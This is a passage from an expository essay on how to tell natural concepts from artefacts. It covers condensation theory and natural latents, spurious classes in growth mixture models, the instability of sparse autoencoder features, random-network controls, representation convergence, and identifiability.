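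Taken literally, the condition would also exclude too much. Nobody can intervene on a dinosaur or a distant galaxy, but both categories support many inferences. A defender could count imaginary interventions, such as doubling a star's mass. These categories would then meet the condition, but the condition would depend on a causal model of stars instead of on practical usefulness. Somebody has to build that model from categories such as *mass* and *star*.

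The same is true of *pneumonia*. Knowing that a patient has it is much more useful to a doctor who has the categories *bacterium* and *antibiotic* than to one who has neither. If we test the usefulness of each latent separately, we will therefore miss much of its value.

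## Judging a whole system of categories at once

Condensation, a theory from Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, scores all of an observer's latents together. The less the observer has to look up to answer questions about the observed variables, the better the score. Like the theory of natural latents, condensation is meant to identify concepts that different observers can count on sharing.

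Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, compares choosing a system of categories to organizing notebooks at an information desk. Visitors can ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of their questions, so the aim is to keep the pile small. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, there should be one notebook on differential equations with both tags. Copying its contents into the two subject notebooks would enlarge the pile for visitors who asked about both subjects, and tagging it with every question would enlarge the pile for visitors who asked about neither.

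Ordinary compression instead aims for the shortest file that records everything. Such a file usually has to be unpacked in full before anyone can use it to answer even one question.

### The conditioned score

In the formal theory, the questions are the observed variables X1, ..., Xn, and the notebooks are latents. Each non-empty subset S of the observed variables has one latent, Y_S, which holds information that helps to reconstruct the variables in S. Three observed variables allow seven latents and 20 allow more than a million, but most latents are usually constants, so they hold no information.

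The latents *above* a variable are those whose subset includes it. Condensation requires that each observed variable can be computed exactly from the latents above it, so no information is lost.

To answer a question about a set of variables Q, the observer fetches every latent whose subset has at least one variable in common with Q. The conditioned score adds up the information in them:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all latents whose subsets contain S and more).

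The amount of information read from the fetched latents can't be lower than H(Q), the entropy of the variables in Q, because those latents determine the variables. Any excess over H(Q) is unnecessary information. A good set of latents has a small excess for every possible question.

Suppose A1 and A2 are observations of a dog that reveal the same fact, such as whether its coat is long, and B1 and B2 both reveal one fact about a teapot. Each fact has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two facts are independent. The table shows the score, in bits, for three ways of sorting the four observations into categories.

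| Question | Entropy | One lumped latent for both facts | A latent for each fact | A record for each variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A1 and B1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With the lumped latent, the observer reads 1 bit too many to answer the question about A1 alone, because learning about the dog also means reading about the teapot. This is the same artefact as the glued pair of breed and glaze, and we can detect it by asking about a single variable. With separate records, the observer reads the same fact twice to answer the question about A1 and A2. Only a system with one latent for each fact requires no extra bits for any question.

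An observer can also store the right information in the wrong place. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. If the observer files the topic under all three words, answering any question takes exactly as many bits as its entropy. If the observer files it under only the last two, the first word's own record has to include the topic as well, and answering a question about the first two words takes 4 bits instead of 3.

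The formula uses conditional entropies because the observer always fetches the broader latents along with the narrower ones, and can use them to encode the narrower ones in fewer bits. In the example of the chest scans from two hospitals, let the observed variables be the left half of the scan, the right half and a blood test that reveals only the disease. The disease belongs under all three, and the hospital's mark belongs under the two halves. The disease and the mark each have an entropy of 1 bit, but the mark adds only 0.47 bits for someone who knows the disease. A question about the left half therefore requires 1.47 bits, which equals the entropy of the left half if we ignore details that appear in only one half. Adding the plain entropies would have given 2 bits.

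Condensation separates the mark from the disease here without anyone sorting the scans by hospital, but only because the blood test reveals the disease and not the mark. It doesn't show which of the two a doctor should care about.

### Perfect condensations

The excess for any question is the sum of two nonnegative quantities. One is the dependence among the fetched latents that the broader latents don't explain. The other is the uncertainty about the fetched latents that remains after observing everything in Q.

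A condensation is perfect if the excess is zero for every question. Since both quantities must then be zero, a set of latents that meets the recovery requirement is perfect exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

- **Each observed variable determines every latent above it.** This is the redundancy condition, but it applies only to the variables in a latent's own subset. A latent about dogs doesn't have to be visible in a teapot.
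- **The broader latents explain all the dependence among the narrower ones.** For someone who knows the latents whose subsets strictly contain S, Y_S is independent of every other latent except those for subsets of S. This plays the part of mediation.

Under Eisenstat's agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same variables contain the same information at or above every subset S. If Alice and Bob each have one, Bob's latents at or above S determine Alice's, and vice versa.

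The proof repeats the earlier argument about the pipe. Suppose Alice has a latent L for the subset {X1, X2, X3}. X1 determines L, and Bob's latents above X1 determine X1, so they also determine L. His latents above X2 determine L for the same reason. These two groups are independent given the latents they share, so the shared latents must determine L. Applying the same argument to these shared latents and his latents above X3 shows that the latents above all three variables determine L.

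The theorem matches all the latents at or above a subset taken together, but individual latents can differ. Take the earlier example of a dog, cat, teapot or spoon whose shape and material each reveal its kind, and add a sound recording that reveals only whether it is breathing. In a perfect condensation, the answer to "is it an animal?" belongs under all three variables. The latent for shape and material then needs one more bit to identify the kind. Alice can use a bit that is 1 for dogs and teapots, while Bob uses one that is 1 for dogs and spoons.

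Both condensations are perfect, although Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's. Someone who also knows whether the thing is an animal can work out either bit from the other. So a perfect condensation can contain *dog or teapot*, as an arbitrary code that completes the partial description given by the broader latent. The agreement theorem does not guarantee that anyone else will use the same code.

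*Animal* has its own latent because the recording is one of the observed variables. If shape and material are the only observed variables, their shared latent is the kind, and neither *animal* nor *dog or teapot* has a separate latent. These two groupings had the same mediation error when the parts were fixed, and scoring latents together is therefore not enough to break the tie. Some observed variable also has to reveal one of the groupings without revealing the exact kind.

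### Animals and utensils

The tie also breaks if each observed variable describes a whole kind. Suppose a visitor who has never encountered dogs, cats, teapots or spoons is about to read a full description of each. The descriptions of dogs and cats share 10 bits of animal facts, and those of teapots and spoons share 10 bits of utensil facts. Each description also has 5 bits of its own, and all these facts are independent.

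The visitor could use the categories *animal* and *utensil* and record each category's shared facts once. With the categories *dog or teapot* and *cat or spoon*, the visitor would have to record both sets of facts twice, because each category contains one animal and one utensil. The scores below are again in bits.

| Question | Entropy | *Animal* and *utensil* | *Dog or teapot* and *cat or spoon* | No shared latents |
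|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 15 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| Dogs and cats | 20 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Dogs and teapots | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A latent for *animal* is worth having because it saves 10 bits whenever somebody asks about dogs and cats together. The latent for dogs and teapots is empty, as it must be in every perfect condensation. The description of dogs and the description of teapots would each have to determine its value, but the two descriptions are independent, so the value can't vary.

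Real dogs and teapots share some properties, such as mass. Cats and spoons have mass too, so mass belongs in a latent for all four kinds. The latent for *dog or teapot* would contain only what dogs and teapots share with each other but not with cats or spoons.

The animal facts count here only because the visitor doesn't know them yet. As Demski points out about a coin's bias, a fact everyone already knows has no entropy, so it is background knowledge and not part of any latent. A zoologist with the same four descriptions might therefore have a much smaller latent for *animal*.

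### Trees and kinds of tree

The category *tree* shows why an observer may need several levels of categories. Suppose someone examines three oaks and three pines. All six trees share 5 bits of general facts, the oaks share another 4 bits, the pines share a different 4 bits, and each tree has 3 bits of its own. All these facts are independent.

The six individual trees have no natural latent. Only the 5 general bits can be read off every tree, but two oaks still share a lot of information beyond those bits, and the mediation error is 16 bits. Adding the facts about oaks and pines to the latent makes the trees independent given the latent, but each tree then leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about it, since an oak provides no information about what is special to pines.

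If the parts are instead the kinds of tree, with one description of oaks and one of pines, the 5 general bits are an exact natural latent, because you can read them off either description and the two descriptions have nothing else in common. So *tree* is natural over kinds of tree, and *oak* is natural over individual oaks.

A perfect condensation over the six trees contains all of this at once. The general facts belong under all six trees, the oak facts under the three oaks, the pine facts under the three pines, and each tree's own details under that tree. A question about one oak takes 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 bits, and a question about an oak and a pine takes 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 19 bits, with no excess in either case.

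### How natural latents fit into condensation

The trees also illustrate three general results that connect the theories.

A condensation yields a weak natural latent over any chosen set of observed variables. To build it, we collect every latent whose subset includes at least two of the chosen variables. Each remaining latent affects at most one chosen variable, so the chosen variables are independent given the collection. If we hide one chosen variable, we can still recover the whole collection, because each latent in it lies above at least one other chosen variable. The errors in independence and recovery are each at most the largest excess in the condensation's scores. For the six trees, the collection contains all 13 bits of general, oak and pine facts, and we can recover them from any five trees.

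The result is a strong natural latent if nearly everything that any of the chosen variables share is common to all of them. This is true of the three oaks, whose natural latent has 9 bits, and of one oak and one pine, whose natural latent has 5 bits. It isn't true of the six trees together, because the oak and pine facts form a level below the general ones. A single condensation can therefore contain many natural latents over different groups of variables.

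In the other direction, any strong natural latent can be turned into a condensation. If N is natural over X1, ..., Xn, we file N under all the variables, file each variable under itself, and leave every other latent empty. The excess for a question Q is then

[Σ H(Xi|N) − H(Q|N)] + H(N|Q),

where the sum runs over the variables in Q. The bracket is the mediation error for those variables, and the last term is the uncertainty about N that they leave. If neither of N's errors is more than e bits, no question has an excess of more than 2e. The uniqueness of exact natural latents then follows from the agreement theorem, because nothing lies above the full set except N itself.

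Condensation is therefore more general than the theory of natural latents, but its guarantee about each latent is slightly different. Two exact natural latents over the same parts determine each other directly, while translating a narrower latent from one condensation into another may require the second condensation's broader latents.

### When the scores are imperfect

Real observations rarely determine all the latents above them. Suppose 100 of the earlier microphones, which are right nine times in ten, each record one call from the dog or cat behind the door. If we make the kind of animal a latent shared by all 100 printouts, a question about one printout takes 1.47 bits instead of 1, because one call is poor evidence about the kind. A question about all 100 takes about 48 bits, which is almost exactly their entropy. Without the shared latent, one printout takes the correct 1 bit, but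 all 100 take 100 bits, about 52 more than they need.

Neither arrangement is better for every question, so which one is better depends on the questions people tend to ask. An observer who only ever asked about single printouts, for example, would have no use for the category *dog*. In a perfect condensation, it doesn't matter which questions people tend to ask, because every score is already at its minimum.

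Some variables have no perfect condensation. If two coins are tossed independently and a third is set to heads exactly when they match, any two of the three coins are independent, so no latent can be visible in more than one of them. But filing the coins separately uses 3 bits for all three, whose joint entropy is only 2 bits, while filing everything under all three uses 2 bits for a single coin, whose entropy is 1 bit. Demski attributes such failures to negative interaction information, which arises when variables share information only in combination.

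The agreement between observers weakens with the scores. Suppose each observed variable leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latents above it, and the groups of Bob's latents compared at each step of the proof share at most m bits beyond what their common members explain. If one of Alice's latents has a subset of k variables, repeating the inequality used earlier for natural latents shows that Bob's latents at or above that subset leave at most

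k × r + (k − 1) × m

bits of uncertainty about it. With r and m both at 0.01, the limit is 0.05 bits for three variables but about 20 bits for a thousand.

Eisenstat's general theorem is more flexible because it lets us look for Alice's latent in a wider collection of Bob's. For example, if Bob stores some facts about oaks in a latent for all the oaks but one, we can find them by searching slightly more widely. The match is then less exact, since the wider collection may also contain a lot of other information.

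Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, develops this into almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents, requires their independence conditions to hold approximately, and requires each latent to be nearly recoverable from any large enough selection of the variables in its subset. A single variable no longer has to be enough to recover the latent. In his example, a set of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them. One total is weak evidence about either die, but many totals involving the same die reveal its bias.

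Two such condensations match more closely when the subsets of different latents within each condensation differ more. If the subsets are well separated in both condensations, each latent in one corresponds to a single latent in the other. If they are well separated in only one, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. Without any separation, each latent is still nearly determined by a small number of latents from the other condensation.

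A random walk, which moves up or down one step at a time, is an example of this last case. One observer might record the walk's position at its midpoint, then at the midpoints of the two halves, and so on. Another might cut the walk at different points. The observers share no individual latent, but a few nearby positions from one record are enough to estimate each position in the other, so both understand the same walk. This is weaker than everyday agreement on concepts, where "dog" in one language is supposed to match a word in another.

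Eisenstat discusses these consequences informally, without stating or proving a theorem. The abstract of his September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, reports a proof that two sets of latents satisfying "some natural information-theoretic hypotheses" are approximately equivalent. Such a proof would not show how many real systems satisfy the hypotheses, and Eisenstat calls for examples less artificial than the dice.

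He expects difficulty with objects at similar scales. Suppose the observed variables are the colours of points in a picture of a tree, and one latent describes the tree's overall shape while another describes a branch. If the branch is tiny, we can recover the overall shape without looking at any of the branch's points. If the branch is a large part of the tree, we can't, so the condition meant to separate the two latents fails.

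The number of points is also a poor measure of evidence, because 100 neighbouring points reveal less about a shape than 100 scattered ones. *Research directions in condensation* suggests letting the theorist specify which selections are informative enough. But this adds another choice, and Eisenstat says it would be more satisfying if that choice were approximately unique.

### Questions chosen in advance

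Condensation still requires choosing how to divide observations into variables. Demski reports that Eisenstat avoids the name "observable variables" because that division already imposes a conceptual scheme. Eisenstat instead calls his starting variables "given", and Demski suggests thinking of them as the questions that interest the observer.

Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and relevance* that the agreement theorem starts from the same kind of assumption as Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem. Observers must already share some variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, before the agreement theorem can show that they share more abstract concepts.

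A bad choice of variables can make the artefacts that the score exposed look like natural categories again. If every observed variable mixes information about the dog and the teapot, as the bags of hairs and chips do, a single latent for both scores perfectly, because no variable is about the dog alone. Overlapping crops of television static also produce a latent, for the pixels they share.

Kirchner makes the same point about text. The observed variables could be word positions, phrases or sections of a document, and each choice allows different latents. For example, a theme that runs through a whole section may have no fixed relation to the fourth or seventh word.

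The results also depend on people asking several questions at once. If every visitor to the information desk asked exactly one, the clerks could keep a complete answer to each question in its own notebook, and shared notebooks would not reduce retrieval. *Animal* would then be no better than having no shared latents, as the first row of the table for animals and utensils shows. Demski finds the assumption of several questions hard to justify except by its results, and suggests counting storage as well as retrieval. Shared notebooks would then save space even if each visitor asked one question. But the best arrangement would depend on how storage is weighted against retrieval, and there is no agreement theorem for that version.

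The score also leaves out the effort of reasoning, as does the requirement for short decoders. When a clerk follows the instructions in the notebooks, the work adds nothing to the score, however long the calculation takes.

Finally, an arbitrary pattern still gets a latent if several variables really share it. Alice's green lines belong under both her picture and Bob's, and since they are an exact natural latent, the resulting condensation is perfect. The customs officers who tax only dogs and teapots are a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a thing's shape and material reveal its kind, and its breathing reveals whether it is an animal. If we add the presence of a customs stamp as another observed variable, *animal* has a latent for shape, material and breathing, and *dog or teapot* has a latent for shape, material and stamp. Each latent contains 1 bit and adds no excess to any question,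 so the two groupings are tied again.

Counting how many variables each latent helps to reconstruct is not a reliable way to break the tie, because the count depends on which variables are listed. An animal's breathing comes with a pulse, body heat and movement, while the stamp comes only with a tick in a ledger, but the customs office could raise the stamp's count by adding more forms to go with it.

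## Latent variables found in data and in neural networks

In the examples so far, the probabilities were known. In practice, an investigator has only a sample and a program that will fit latent variables to almost any sample. Some of the fitted latents will be artefacts of the sample or of the program. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, and researchers who look inside neural networks now face it too.

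### Classes fitted to a single population

A *latent class model* sorts people into classes so that their answers or test scores are independent of one another within each class, which is the mediation condition. The model doesn't require any single answer to reveal the class, so it doesn't impose the redundancy condition.

Mediation alone is easy to achieve by adding classes. Suppose two tests measure one continuous ability, and their scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. The tests share 0.74 bits of information. Splitting people into an upper and a lower half on the first test gives a 1-bit latent that leaves 0.35 bits of the dependence unexplained (the mediation error). The second test leaves 0.62 bits of uncertainty about which half a person is in (the redundancy error). Splitting people into eight equal classes instead lowers the mediation error, but the label now has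 3 bits. The second test can supply at most 0.74 of them, so the redundancy error is at least 2.26 bits. A method that rewards only mediation will therefore keep adding classes as long as the sample can support them, even though the population contains no distinct groups.

Psychologists often use a related method, the growth mixture model, for repeated scores from the same people, such as their alcohol use from the teenage years to adulthood. Each class has its own typical growth curve, and its members vary around that curve in a bell-shaped distribution. Within a class, a person's starting level and rate of growth explain most of the dependence between their scores. A second class therefore improves the fit mainly when a single bell-shaped distribution doesn't match the shape of the data.

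*Mixture class recovery* summarises a 2003 study in which Bauer and Curran simulated data from a single population. A model with several classes could appear to be the best one when the data did not follow a bell curve. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*. If one group's scores have a long upper tail, a single bell curve can't follow it, so the program uses at least one more class to fit the tail. Researchers use the same fit statistics whether they want to find groups of people or only approximate an oddly shaped curve, and those statistics don't distinguish the two cases.

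Guerra-Peña and colleagues reused Bauer and Curran's growth model, in which one group takes a test five times and its average score rises steadily. They generated 6,000 data sets, 500 for each combination of three shapes and four sample sizes from 50 to 3,200. One shape was a bell curve, and the others had a skewness of 1 and 1.6, compared with 2 for an exponential distribution. They fitted models with one and two classes to each data set. Because the data came from a single group, any preference for two classes was a false positive. Only the "skew *t*" model, which lets each class have a lopsided shape and heavy tails, kept the false-positive rate below 5% for every shape and sample size. The fitting program failed to reach a solution for this model in 2% to 19% of the data sets, depending on the condition.

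Real data can be more skewed than the data in these simulations. Guerra-Peña and colleagues also examined the reading scores of 3,856 American children, which had a skewness of 1.97 at the start of kindergarten. *Extending Growth Mixture Models Using Continuous Non-Elliptical Distributions* (2017) describes a similar experiment, with 100 simulated data sets for each condition and models of up to six classes. The ordinary model found too many classes both when people's growth departed from a bell curve and when only the measurement errors did, and it tended to find more in the first case.

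Allowing classes to be skewed can prevent a model from finding a false minority, but it can just as easily hide a real one, because a large ordinary group and a small high-scoring group can together produce the same lopsided curve as one skewed class. Investigators can't tell which has happened from the shape of the data, so they need other evidence.

*Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén's commentary on Bauer and Curran's work, proposes checking the classes against other knowledge as well as with statistical tests. Its example uses the development of mathematics achievement between grades 7 and 10 to predict who will drop out of high school. Dropping out is not one of the fitted scores, but slices of a continuum would still pass a simple version of this test, because pupils in the lowest slice of ability will probably drop out more often even if no distinct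 group exists. A stricter test would be whether a pupil's exact scores still help to predict dropping out once the pupil's class is known. If they do, the class does not mediate between the scores and the outcome.

Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) point out that researchers often want to interpret their classes as literal subpopulations. But *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that most applications are unlikely to recover real groups, and that in many cases there are probably none to recover. This is a judgement about the field rather than a measured error rate. We can't use simulations to measure what share of published classes is spurious, because researchers know how many groups there are in simulated data but not in data from patients.

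### Features that change with the random seed

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. Researchers train a small network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to reconstruct each list accurately as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are directions in the space of possible lists. Researchers infer what a feature might mean from the text that activates it. The autoencoder's training objective is close to condensation's requirement that the latents determine the observed variables, but it includes neither mediation nor redundancy.

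If the features are really in the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same data should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with a small language model, Pythia 160M. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its similarity to the same partner reached 0.7 on two measures, one comparing what activates the features and the other comparing what they contribute to the reconstruction.

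In tests on Pythia, two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. Across nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

Some of the features that didn't recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, but its partner in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A clear description therefore doesn't guarantee that another run will find the same feature.

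Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed this up by training 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. These figures suggest greater stability than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules. After training on ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 8% of features were still unstable.

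Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off features at random. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's prediction of the next token much less than removing stable ones did, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, so many unstable features seem to respond to fragments of spelling.

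The unstable features rarely recurred, but the region of the space they covered did. Similarly, one person can describe a position on a map by its distances north and east, and another by its distances north-east and north-west. Both descriptions cover the same map equally accurately, but they have no direction in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%. This shows that shared planes can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared planes cause all the instability in real networks.

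Two runs can capture the same information in a region and still divide it into different features, as with the odd vocabularies for dogs and teapots.

Some types of autoencoder are much more stable than others. These are Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2. "Active features" is the average number in use at once, and "variation explained" measures reconstruction accuracy.

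| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most stable type of autoencoder also reconstructs the activity least accurately, so stability can't be the only goal. A program that returned the same dictionary for any data would be perfectly stable. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided the trade-off by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new autoencoder from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable. This method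 requires training several autoencoders first, and they don't claim that a single run could do as well.

These experiments all test for convergence, which natural latents should lead to, but they do not test for mediation or redundancy. The conditions are also easy, because every run learns from the same activity. An artefact in the data, such as the hospital's mark on its scans, could therefore reappear with every seed.

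### Trained networks and random ones

Another check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had its original weights from before training, the second had every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size, and the third had every weight replaced except those that convert tokens into numbers and back. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

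They trained autoencoders on all of these and took 100 features from each. A language model described each feature, and they tested how well the description identified the words that activated it. For many models and layers, random networks scored close to the trained network. The noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

In the random networks, a typical feature responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". The trained networks had these too, but their later layers also had features that responded to many different words with a common theme. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the words that activated each feature. The entropy rose through the layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones.

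The feature for "trainers" corresponds to a real regularity in the text. A random network transforms the same word consistently, so the autoencoder can recover that regularity. The feature is an artefact only if someone presents it as something the network learned. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may find learned features in trained networks, and conclude only that a high average description score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found them.

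Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. First they made artificial activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity accurately even when most of the features it has learned are wrong.

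They then trained autoencoders on real activity from the language model Gemma 2 2B, while keeping parts of each autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a feature that detects a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

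The strongest of these versions was only partly random, because its dictionary directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the variation explained fell from 85% to 58% in one design, and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6 in another. But even with fixed directions, the score for detecting concepts could equal that of a trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

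Retraining with new seeds would reveal a dictionary of fixed random directions, because two such dictionaries would share almost no directions. It also reveals random networks: when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, even though many features still received high description scores.

The concept-detection test is also a limited test of redundancy. It shows that a person can identify a concept from one layer's activity, but not that they could identify it from other layers or other passages. None of the random controls tests mediation.

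### Agreement between different networks

Two autoencoders trained on the same network are very similar, but "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that even a network trained on pictures and one trained on text will converge on similar representations. To test this, researchers give two networks matching items, such as pictures and their captions, and measure whether items with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

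Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks even when the extra similarity isn't real. A short calculation shows how this can happen with centered kernel alignment, a common measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two networks each turn n items into lists of d random numbers, with no connection between the lists. The standard form of the measure then gives a score of roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 items, the score is about 0.09 for lists of 100 numbers and 0.80 for lists of 4,000. In the longer lists, nearly every pair of items is about equally dissimilar in both networks, and this match raises the score.

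Gröger and colleagues corrected for the problem by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched, recalculating the score many times, and using the results as a baseline. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared in global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. The networks still agreed on which items are closest to one another, but not on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

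*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports a further test of 204 pairs of models. Under a loose standard of agreement, larger vision models generally matched better, both on local neighbourhoods and on a global measure of which items link to which. As the standard became stricter about exactly how similar the items were, the corrected scores fell and the advantage of larger models faded. This suggests that the models still agree on some global structure when the measure ignores exact distances.

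Two networks can share neighbourhoods, meaning that they agree on which items are most alike, without sharing categories. Similarly, two biologists could agree on which gulls most resemble one another at every point around the Arctic and still draw the species boundaries in different places. So the surviving agreement on neighbourhoods doesn't show that networks have the same discrete concepts, which Wentworth's version of the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

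Agreement between a picture network and a text network is some evidence of redundancy, because it suggests that a picture alone and its caption alone each contain enough information to place an item among the same neighbours. But people usually write captions after seeing the picture, so they have already selected what the two will share. The comparison also doesn't test mediation, because pictures and captions may have much in common that the neighbourhoods don't explain.

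### What identifiability guarantees

These disagreements all raise the question of whether more data would resolve them. Identifiability theory is the study of which hidden variables an investigator could recover from unlimited data, ignoring harmless changes such as renaming their values.

An answer can depend on the number of measurements, as in the earlier microphone example. Each microphone was right nine times in ten, and two printouts matched 82% of the time. Someone who knows only the printouts can't work out those accuracies. The printouts would match just as often if the first microphone were always right and the second were right 82% of the time, or if their accuracies were 95% and about 86%. Each of these explanations has a different latent, and each latent mediates exactly.

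A third microphone removes the ambiguity. Suppose that dogs and cats are equally common and that each microphone is equally accurate for both. If all three pairs match 82% of the time, then either every microphone is right 90% of the time or every one is wrong 90% of the time, which only swaps the names "dog" and "cat". The latent is therefore identifiable, even though one printout leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal. Identifiability doesn't require redundancy, because investigators can agree on the correct model even when they can't be sure of an animal's species from one printout.

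Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove a much more general result about learning from several classes of observations. They assume that each class depends on only some of the hidden concepts. By comparing any two classes, a learner can then separate the concepts that belong to only one of them from the rest. For example, if one class of pictures varies in coat length and lighting while another varies in glaze and lighting, the learner can separate coat length and glaze from lighting.

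*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* proves that a learner can recover every concept that affects some classes and not others, if there are enough classes that depend on different combinations of concepts. The paper calls this requirement structural diversity. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, the learner can still recover those. It can also recover which concepts belong to which classes. Concepts that don't depend on the class need an additional sparsity condition. The theorems don't assume a particular type of concept or formula connecting concepts to data.

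Structural diversity handles glued latents much as condensation does. If coat length and glaze always occurred in the same classes, comparing the classes would give no reason to separate them, just as the bags of hairs and chips gave no reason to separate breed from glaze. But someone still has to supply the classes. If the classes are hospitals, a hidden variable the method recovers may be the mark of an X-ray machine.

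The guarantee also holds only if the data came from a process of the assumed kind, and the theorem provides no way to check this. Zheng and colleagues report supporting experiments on artificial and real data, but a finite sample and an imperfect training method can still produce the wrong answer, as happened with the autoencoders with known features. An identifiable concept may also affect only one of the parts, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the concept is natural, which the translatability theorem requires.

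### Measuring the two errors directly

None of these studies measures both the mediation error and the redundancy error of a latent, and a search of preprints found no study that does so for real data or a trained network. Wentworth and Lorell support their standard example, the temperature of distant regions of a gas, with a physical argument instead of measurements. Their clustering of iris flowers comes closest to a direct test, but it measured only weak redundancy.

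The redundancy error is the easier one to put an upper limit on. An investigator can train a program to predict the latent from one part and measure its average loss in bits on new examples. Apart from sampling error, the true redundancy error can't be larger than this loss, so a low loss shows that the error is small. If the loss is high, the error may still be small, because a better predictor might exist.

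It is harder to show that a latent satisfies mediation than to show that it satisfies redundancy. To test mediation, an investigator can shuffle one part among the examples within each value of the latent, then train a program to tell real pairs of parts from shuffled ones. If the program succeeds on new examples, the parts still share information that the latent doesn't explain. If it fails, either the latent mediates or the program is too weak to find the remaining dependence.

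Small samples can also make a good mediator look bad. Suppose two parts, each with 20 possible values, are independent within a class. If an investigator estimates their mutual information by counting combinations in 1,000 examples from that class, the result will average about (19 × 19)/(2 × 1,000 × ln 2) = 0.26 bits instead of 0. Shuffling the examples gives a baseline for this error, as it did for the similarity scores. But the activity of a network layer has far too many possible values to count combinations.

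Features from sparse autoencoders are also difficult to test because each one is rarely active. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. A yes-or-no variable with that frequency of "yes" has an entropy of only 0.04 bits, so its redundancy error must be judged as a proportion of that entropy, as with the three-legged grey dogs. It can also explain at most 0.04 bits of the dependence between two parts, so a test of mediation would have to score many features together.
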